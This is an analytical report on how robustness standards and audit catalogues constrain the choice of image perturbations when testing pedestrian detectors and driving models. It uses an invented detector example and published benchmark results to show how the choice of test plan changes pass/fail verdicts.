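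Both plans test single pictures, although the carmaker ultimately needs the car to stop. In the draft, ISO/IEC distinguish several kinds of expected behaviour. *Stability* means that the output doesn't change under a perturbation, and *sensitivity* concerns whether any change stays within limits. *Reachability* concerns whether a system that acts on the network's outputs can end up in certain states, such as driving into a pedestrian. Testing reachability requires coherent sequences of inputs. ISO/IEC recommend statistical methods for this only if there are few enough possible outputs and the tester runs enough sequences. A provider that specifies only stability can use either plan unchanged.

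### Documents under which the mild plan can pass

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 sets no requirements, so it rules out neither plan. But a provider could cite the document's annex to defend the mild plan. The contents list on DIN's website has headings for noising and blurring but none for fog. The closest heading to low sun is blooming, an effect of overexposure. If an assessor compared the two plans with these headings, the mild plan would look like the better match.

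The best argument against the mild plan is in the main text, where ISO/IEC (2021) describe suitable test data as spanning "the input conditions of interest for the target application". They also mention that examples exploring the extremes of the domain can affect robustness. An assessor can quote both passages to persuade the provider, but can't reject the plan on the basis of a technical report.

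Both plans initially fail AIC4 because criterion SR-05 requires the provider to attack the model, and neither plan includes an attack. Once the provider adds one, the available summaries of AIC4 describe no criterion that the mild plan would fail. The 15 fog and sun tests don't count toward SR-05, although the city would probably find them more useful than the attack.

The disclosure rule in BSI's criteria is the most useful one for the city, because a provider that followed the mild plan would have to report that it had tested slight noise and blur. If the city wants to count pedestrians in November, it could then ask about fog or look for another service.

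BSI contrasts this with ALTAI, which it describes as a list of questions that nobody can formally check in an audit. Scher and colleagues count 135 yes-or-no questions in ALTAI. A provider could answer "yes" to a robustness question after either plan, and a reader would need a description of the tests to tell which plan was used. Grades have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues describe a German specification, VDE SPEC, that rates aspects of an AI system from A to G. If the provider chose the perturbations behind such a grade, a detector that passed only the mild plan could get a better grade than one that narrowly failed the road plan.

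### Documents under which the provider's own analysis rules it out

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 should rule out the mild plan, because its subclause on verification and validation states that the domain of use "shall be covered as much as possible" with complete and representative data. This detector's domain includes streets with 100 metres of visibility, which slightly noisy pictures taken in clear weather don't represent. The subclause also gives changes in lighting as an example of a perturbation for a vision system that works in daylight, so a provider would have difficulty explaining why it left out low sun.

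The provider could still point to the words "as much as possible" and argue that pictures of pedestrians in fog are scarce, but this is a weak excuse when software can add fog to existing pictures. The provider's case is stronger if it describes the domain only as "town streets in daylight", without specifying visibility, because the assessor would then have to argue that the domain includes foggy mornings.

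The mild plan is still possible under the rule on combinations. The provider can test noise and blur together at both levels, which adds four tests, and argue that it has covered the meaningful combinations of its perturbations. ISO/IEC also write in the draft that added noise generally represents perturbations that can "realistically occur in the system environment". This sentence has no "shall", so a provider whose noise is unrealistically weak doesn't violate it.

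DIN SPEC 92001-2 has the provider analyse the likelihood and impact of corruption (clause 5.4.3) before the evaluation (clause 5.4.4). For the braking function, low sun is likely on any clear morning or evening, and a missed pedestrian could die, so a plan that tests only slight noise and blur would be hard to justify. The document's contents list also includes *sample selection bias* among the terms for corruption robustness. Test pictures taken only in clear weather would be an example, because they leave out conditions that the system will meet.

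Under both plans, the specification's separate clauses on adversarial robustness would require the provider either to run an attack test or to show by analysis that attacks are unlikely enough to ignore. Such an analysis may be possible for a car's camera, but is harder for a cloud service to which strangers can upload pictures.

The mild plan would fall short of two requirements in the Fraunhofer catalogue. RI-01 requires the provider to examine the disturbances expected in the application, and the examples include weather. ME-01 requires the provider to show that its test data suit those disturbances. The assessor would also expect more than minimal effort, because Poretschkin and colleagues give pedestrian detection in autonomous vehicles as an example of a high need for protection.

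The provider could try to keep the mild plan by placing fog and low sun outside the application boundary. The risk area on intercepting errors would then apply, and its example of a foreseeable failure is an optical system in poor imaging conditions. Since people could get hurt, the provider could hardly justify omitting a fog detector. It would have to test how reliably and quickly that detector works, so it would need a second test plan.

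Under the ISO/IEC draft, a provider can similarly achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator. The test then checks whether the system detects the condition. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second, so it would have to detect the fog well before a pedestrian appears in it.

The road plan isn't complete under the Fraunhofer catalogue either. For pedestrian detection, criterion CR-01 suggests expressing the boundary as a degree of occlusion, which neither plan tests. The provider would have to add pictures of people partly hidden behind parked cars or explain why occlusion doesn't matter. The catalogue also requires a systematic search for weaknesses. In one example, developers find a picture in which the detector missed a person in a red sweater, then search the data for similar pictures to see whether the error is systematic. Tests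 with fog and low sun might never reveal such a weakness.

SC-ME-06, an item on ordinary cases, covers combinations of parameters. Ideally, the provider tests all possible combinations in the real world, such as every combination of colour, variety and size for a machine that sorts apples. If the provider shows that this isn't possible, it has to choose the most important cases and justify the choice. Complete coverage is clearly impossible for the detector, because the provider can't make fog and a low sun occur together. The provider could therefore leave this combination out of its road tests if it gave a good reason, while the ISO/IEC draft would still require it if it counts as meaningful.

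*A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) builds on the Fraunhofer catalogue. Brunner and colleagues point out that the catalogue, unlike the other guidelines they review, proposes several technical methods as well as measures for the development process. Their framework requires a system to handle minor disturbances in regular cases and major ones in irregular cases. The mild plan tests only minor disturbances, so it would cover half of this at best. But Brunner and colleagues don't specify in general where minor disturbances end and major ones begin, and the first of their three objectives for robustness is that the provider define the application boundary.

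### Documents under which the operating limit rules it out

The automotive guidance, ISO/PAS 8800, gives the clearest reason to reject the mild plan. The carmaker has specified visibility of at least 100 metres, so boundary value analysis calls for tests at and around 100 metres, and the mild plan has none. Because the limit comes from the carmaker's specification, the assessor doesn't need to judge how much fog is realistic.

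Even the road plan needs a small change. It stops exactly at 100 metres, and boundary value analysis would probably add a test just beyond the limit, for example at 90 metres. The lowest sun angle is a bigger problem because the carmaker has stated no limit for the sun, so nothing supports stopping at 10 degrees rather than at 5 or 0. Under ISO 21448, the carmaker would have to find the angles at which the detector stops detecting people.

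Requirement 7 from the BSI and ZF project would also rule out the mild plan, because slight blur can't reasonably be called the worst case for a car. Under this requirement, the evaluator chooses the conditions, so the provider can't decide whether even the road plan is sufficient. An evaluator might choose heavy rain at dusk, which neither plan includes.

None of this protects the city, because the automotive documents don't apply to a cloud service that counts people in recorded video. The provider could run the road plan for the carmaker and the mild plan for the city and still follow the guidance for each product.

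Results for one product also don't automatically hold for the other. In the car, the network may run on a small chip with rounded weights. The deployment subclause of the ISO/IEC draft recommends checking that such a change doesn't push the network past its thresholds. If the provider ran the road plan only on its cloud servers, it should repeat the tests on the chip. This is only a recommendation, so a provider that skips it can still claim conformity.

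### Which constraints narrow the choice most

Counting the possible test plans helps to compare the constraints. Suppose the provider considers six families: noise, blur, rain, fog, low sun and dirt on the lens. It can leave each one out or test it up to one of four strengths, which gives five options per family and 5⁶ = 15,625 possible plans.

An example list rules out none of these plans. If a risk analysis identifies rain, fog and low sun as relevant, a plan must include all three, which leaves 4³ × 5³ = 8,000 plans. If the operational design domain also states a physical limit for each of the three and the carmaker has to test up to it, their strengths are fixed too, and 5³ = 125 plans remain. A requirement to test combinations rules out at most the 25 plans with fewer than two families.

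The count treats every plan as equally tempting, which isn't realistic, and a duty to justify can't be counted at all because its effect depends on the assessor. With these reservations, the constraints rank as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. **A physical operating limit.** It determines how strong the perturbation must be, and outsiders can check it with a measuring instrument.
2. **A duty to analyse risks.** It mainly determines the families. Once the provider has written "fog" in its own analysis, a test plan without fog contradicts it.
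3. **A duty to justify.** It applies to every choice, including the threshold and the data, but any reason will do until somebody rejects it.
4. **A required combination test.** It adds tests for the perturbations that the provider has already chosen, so a provider that starts with noise and blur ends up with noisy, blurred pictures.
5. **An example list.** It can remind an honest provider of something it forgot, but another provider can use it as an excuse.

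The order of the middle three can change. If an independent expert who knew the roads could reject a plan, the duty to justify would move up to second place and might matter as much as the operating limit. A combination test also becomes much more valuable once the other constraints ensure that the right perturbations are on the list. Nine of the 15 tests in the road plan are combinations, and they include the hardest conditions for the detector.

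The operating limit also has a weakness, because the carmaker sets it. If the carmaker specified visibility of at least 400 metres, a person 30 metres ahead would keep about 80% of their contrast, and the fog test would be nearly as easy as the mild plan. But the carmaker would then have to sell a braking function that isn't meant for moderate fog, and ISO 21448 would still require it to consider foreseeable misuse. A provider that quietly stops at blur level 2 doesn't face this disadvantage, because few buyers know what level 2 means.

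### Where the assessor only reviews the reasons

Even in the road plan, five numbers come from the provider or the carmaker: the visibility of 100 metres, the sun angle of 10 degrees, the permitted drop of five points, the overlap of one half and the number of clear pictures. Under most of the documents, an assessor can question these numbers but not replace them.

The Fraunhofer catalogue shows this division by labelling each requirement with the evidence it calls for: documentation, a process or a test. The provider chooses the disturbances, the boundary, the targets and the coverage under RI-01 and CR-01 to CR-03, which call only for documentation. It carries out the tests under ME-05 and ME-06, which also call for a process and a test. The assessor can therefore check the results by repeating the measurements, but has to judge the choices from the documentation.

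Suppose the provider justifies the mild plan like this: "Noise and blur are standard in research, and level 2 is the strongest blur that our camera produces." It is true that noise and blur are standard in research, but that is irrelevant to the braking function. The assessor can ask for measurements to support the claim about the camera. Even if that claim is correct, it explains only why the blur tests stop at level 2, not why the plan leaves out fog. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, an expert could reject this justification as incomplete. Under the ISO/IEC draft, it isn't clear whether an assessor can reject a justification for being weak, so the assessor would do better to rely on the duty to cover the domain.

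Under AIC4, the reasons matter less because the city decides whether slight blur is enough. Requirement 7 is the only entry in the table that requires the evaluator to justify the conditions.

A certificate for the provider's management system wouldn't settle the matter either. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the Fraunhofer catalogue with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

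ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't mean that a particular AI system complies with the EU's AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue can't prove compliance on its own either, because Fraunhofer completed it before the Act was final. Of the two, only the catalogue has detailed criteria for an individual system's technical characteristics. A provider with a certified management system could have followed either test plan, so a carmaker that cares about fog should ask for the plan as well as the certificate.

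A weak test plan can also stay in use for years once an assessor has accepted it. If the detector's life cycle includes a re-evaluation, for example halfway through, the ISO/IEC draft requires the provider to reproduce the initial verification and validation. A provider that first tested only slight noise and blur would then repeat those tests. The draft also recommends using data that represent the domain of use at the time of the re-evaluation, which gives the assessor another chance to ask for fog tests.

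## Whether the choice of perturbations changes the verdict

Who chooses the perturbations matters only if the choice can change whether a system passes. The figures for the pedestrian detector are invented but plausible, and they show how this could happen. The detector finds 94.0% of pedestrians in clear daytime pictures. It passes if perturbations lower this recall by no more than five percentage points, to 89.0%.

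### One detector under the two plans

In the mild plan, the detector's recall is 93.4% and 92.5% with sensor noise at levels 1 and 2, and 92.9% and 91.2% with blur at the same levels. The largest drop is 2.8 points, so the detector passes.

The road plan gives these values for recall, in per cent:

| Visibility | No low sun | Sun at 30° | Sun at 20° | Sun at 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94.0 (no test) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
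| 400 metres | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.8 | 88.9 |
| 200 metres | 92.7 | 91.9 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 100 metres | 90.1 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 78.4 |

The detector passes all six tests with only fog or only low sun, but fails five of the nine tests that combine them. In the hardest of these, it misses more than a fifth of the pedestrians. The rule counts only the worst result, so the detector fails the road plan.

If the provider instead averages the 15 drops, the result is 4.1 points and the detector passes. The average of the nine combinations alone is 5.7 points, and the detector would fail. Adding six easier tests therefore turns a fail into a pass, although the detector still misses just as many people in fog.

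The failure would still occur if fog and sun didn't make each other worse, because their separate drops add up to 7.5 points in the hardest combination. But a provider that stopped testing at 200 metres and 20 degrees would find no drop above 3.8 points.

A very good or very poor detector would get the same verdict under both plans. Only results from real models can show how often the choice of plan changes the verdict.

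### Eleven driving models, five corruptions

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares models that turn camera images into a driving plan. A simulation-based measure scores each four-second plan from 0 to 100 across 12,146 test scenes. Every model received the same corrupted images, with the strengths fixed in advance: Gaussian blur with a radius of 4, brightness halved, motion blur 15 pixels long, JPEG compression at quality 10, and noise with a standard deviation of 25 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

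Fu and colleagues set no pass mark, but their scores show what one would do. These are the drops for four of the models:

| Model | Blur | Dimming | Motion blur | JPEG | Noise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 3.37 | 0.53 | 2.69 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 1.95 |
| Qwen-Drive | 2.29 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 3.96 | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| AutoVLA | 5.28 | 9.07 | 4.33 | 6.61 | 2.49 | 5.56 |
| OneVL | 1.95 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

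If a model may lose at most three points, ReCogDrive-2B fails a blur test but passes a JPEG test, while Qwen-Drive does the opposite. Both models pass if the tester averages each model's five score drops, but fail if the tester uses the largest drop. AutoVLA loses nine points when the images are dark but would pass a test that used only noise.

OneVL and five more of the 11 earlier models in the comparison pass whichever test the provider picks. For the remaining five, the verdict depends on the corruption. If the limit were five points, the verdict would depend on the corruption for only two models. The freedom to choose the corruption therefore matters most for models near the limit, whose providers also have the strongest reason to use it.

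The ranking of the models changes too. In snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models swap places relative to their order on clear pictures. A buyer in a snowy region who picks the model with the best clear-weather score could easily choose the wrong one.

### What a fixed list achieved

ImageNet-C, the benchmark with 15 corruptions at five severities, was an early attempt to take the choice of perturbations away from the tester. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted it to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". They published the corrupted images and a formula for averaging the results. They also discouraged researchers from training on the listed corruptions and expected anyone who did to disclose it.

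A fixed list of corruptions makes results comparable as long as everybody runs all of it. *SwordBench*, however, gives detailed results for only two of the 19 available corruptions (15 main ones and four spares). It chose Gaussian noise and shot noise because only these reduced accuracy consistently across models. Selecting corruptions this way is reasonable in research, but a standard that used its list to decide who passes would have to forbid it.

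Which corruptions are on the list also affects the average. Of the 15, three are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes two corruptions as overlapping when networks' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. If the three kinds of noise overlap, a provider that improves its model against noise gets credit for it three times.

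### Whether gains carry over to other corruptions

A good result on a fixed list is worth much more if it predicts how the model copes with disturbances that aren't on the list. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this by building 30 new corruptions and selecting the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that a network with standard training made about as many errors on the new list as on the old one. Then they tested networks whose developers had altered the training pictures to make them more robust:

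| Training method | Errors on ImageNet-C | Errors on the new list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, and AugMix mixes several edited copies of a picture. Their error rates are nearly equal on the old list of perturbations. If a buyer accepted an error rate of at most 54%, both would pass on the old list, but only AugMix would pass on the new one. AugMix's advantage over standard training falls from 8.9 points on the old list to 5.3 on the new one, while Patch Gaussian's falls from 8.8 to 1.1.

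The developers didn't need to train on the listed corruptions to get these gains. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture, for example, looks much like motion blur. Mintun and colleagues measured such similarity as the distance between a test corruption c and the closest alteration a used in training:

d = minimum over a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

Here f is the average change an alteration makes to a network's internal representation of the pictures. The study tested 512 combinations of nine simple edits on a set of small photographs. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

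A rule against training on the listed corruptions is therefore weak protection, because a provider can follow it and still train on similar ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest reserving some types of corruption for the final test. For a sector standard, this would be stricter than keeping only the exact settings secret, because a model trained on many kinds of blur could pass a secret blur test and still fail in fog.

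*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) similarly reports that networks trained on some corruptions were, with a few exceptions, robust only to those corruptions. Networks trained to resist projected gradient descent, the many-step attack, became less robust to changes in contrast.

Fu and colleagues found much the same in 2026. When they trained a driving model on blurred and darkened pictures as well as clear ones, its average drop under those two corruptions fell from 2.20 points to 0.38, with no loss on clear pictures. In one training run, the average drop under motion blur, JPEG compression and noise also fell by 0.61 points, but almost all of that improvement came from motion blur. Training on a broader range of corruptions extended the benefit to more of them, so a provider doesn't have to fix one disturbance at a time.

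### How the old list has aged

Developers now train image models on huge web collections that contain many blurred and compressed pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur in such collections, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Across nine models trained on the same web collection, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new distortions, compared with an average of about 10 on other common benchmarks.

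The new list could lose its value in the same way. When Li and colleagues trained one model on the six distortions, its accuracy on pictures with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures hardly changed. They ask others not to train models on the benchmark.

An old list of perturbations can still be the right one for a particular product. A model that has seen millions of blurred pictures is better at handling blur, and farmers' photographs of potato leaves won't look like mosaics. ImageNet-C's age is mainly a problem for someone who wants to know how a model will handle unfamiliar perturbations.

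Severity levels are not a dependable guide to how much a corruption harms a model, even for familiar corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. A weak frosted-glass blur lowered their scores by 8.1 points on average on one set of questions, more than most other corruptions did at high severity. The weak blur sometimes lowered scores more than stronger versions of it did. A tester who checks only the strongest permitted level can miss such a failure, so the boundary tests for cars need some tests at milder levels alongside them.

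### Artificial and real weather

The road plan relies on filters, which may not match real fog and sun. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road, car or person. They compared the models' results under the 15 artificial corruptions with those on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

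Averaged over all the corruptions, the artificial results were a fairly good guide to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.759. For snow alone it was 0.867. For fog it was only 0.349, so performance in artificial fog explained about 12% of the differences between models in real fog. The frost filter predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did, with a correlation of 0.680. The correlation between performance under artificial brightness changes and performance in real night-time conditions was 0.270.

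A provider could therefore choose the right family, fog, and still get a poor prediction. All these results are for severity 3, which Agnihotri and colleagues chose because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. A better fog filter or a different severity might improve the prediction.

They also found that the average and the worst result put models in nearly the same order, and concluded that the two are interchangeable. This is good evidence that a buyer who only wants to compare models needn't worry much about averaging. But the choice of measure still matters when there is a fixed pass mark. With a five-point limit, the invented detector would pass on its average drop of 4.1 points and fail on its worst drop of 15.6, even if both measures ranked ten detectors identically. A standard that allowed both measures would need a different limit for each.

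### What published assessments reveal

Experiments use open models and public data, and companies that test their own products rarely publish the details. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the procedure of Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. In this procedure, the requirement must state how much the model's behaviour may change at a given strength of perturbation. An engineer then selects a tool and runs the test.

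If the model misses the limit only slightly, the engineer may reduce the perturbation's strength until the model passes. With sun at 10 degrees and 400 metres of visibility, the invented detector loses 5.1 points, so the engineer could raise the sun a little and retest. This is a sensible way to find where the detector stops being reliable, but the report must also state the original requirement, or a near miss will look like a pass. Awadid and Robert also describe reducing the strength towards zero regardless of the threshold. This would give the buyer a full curve of performance against strength, to which it could apply its own limit.

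The programme's partners tried the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in industry. The results are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a different perturbation would have changed any verdicts.

Fraunhofer has also tested industrial systems. *KI-Zuverlässigkeit in der Produktion* (Gannamaneni, Haedecke and Pintz, 2025) presents three factory cases in which specialised tools are used to find systematic weaknesses in AI models. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern* describes one of the institute's tools, which randomly alters test inputs and keeps the altered ones that cause errors or trigger model behaviour not seen in earlier tests. This leaves the provider less room to pick a convenient perturbation strength, but someone still has to decide which kinds of alteration the tool may use.

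The traffic-sign audit by BSI, ZF and TÜViT is still the clearest published case, because it specifies the rain filter, the attack and the attack's budget. Alagarswamy and colleagues rated their worst-case requirement as highly testable, but judged that making it concrete for a particular use takes major effort. For example, measuring accuracy in heavy rain is easy once someone has defined heavy rain. Only one team chose that definition for the audit, so the audit can't show whether another team would have chosen the same one.

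### Whether assessors agree

There appears to be no published study in which several assessors independently applied one of these catalogues to the same system, so it is unknown how much their choices of perturbation, or their verdicts, would differ.

The closest exercise tested a language model on ordinary benchmarks, without perturbations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports how institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model in late 2024. On school mathematics problems, the American team measured 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the differences to how their programs read the answers and how long they allowed the answers to be. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%. With a pass mark of 90%, these technical differences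 would have made the model fail on Singapore's first result.

On a reading test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions, and their scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. Debugging can't remove this difference, because none of the teams had made a mistake. Somebody would have to decide which instructions are appropriate, just as somebody has to decide how much fog is appropriate. The teams also met every week, so the scores of assessors working alone might differ more.

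Another comparison is closer to judging documents. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors each scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched in 60.0% of cases and differed by at most one level in 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalises larger disagreements. This is decent agreement, but a one-level difference changes the verdict if the pass mark lies between the two scores.

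The assessors disagreed mostly where the evidence was a written description with no specific item to inspect. This is a bad sign for the duty to justify, because a justification is largely a written description. The pattern suggests that assessors would agree more readily on "visibility of 100 metres, from the vehicle's specification" than on "noise appropriate to the intended use". But it comes from two assessors using a security checklist, so it is weak evidence of how experts would judge a fog test.

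Experiments on models show that the choice of test can change the verdict, but only repeated assessments can show whether requiring assessors to give reasons makes them agree more. To test this, researchers could give the same systems and documents to several assessors working alone. Half of the assessors, chosen at random, would use a catalogue that requires them to justify every perturbation and threshold, and the other half would use the same catalogue without that requirement. The researchers would then compare the perturbation families, severities and verdicts within each half.

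The systems would have to be borderline cases, because if they all resembled OneVL, which passes every test with a three-point limit, the assessors would agree whatever the catalogue required. The comparison would also have to account for chance agreement, because two assessors who each pass 70% of systems at random would agree 58% of the time. The researchers would also need to know how the systems perform in actual use, because assessors who all accept blur at level 2 would agree with each other but might all be wrong.
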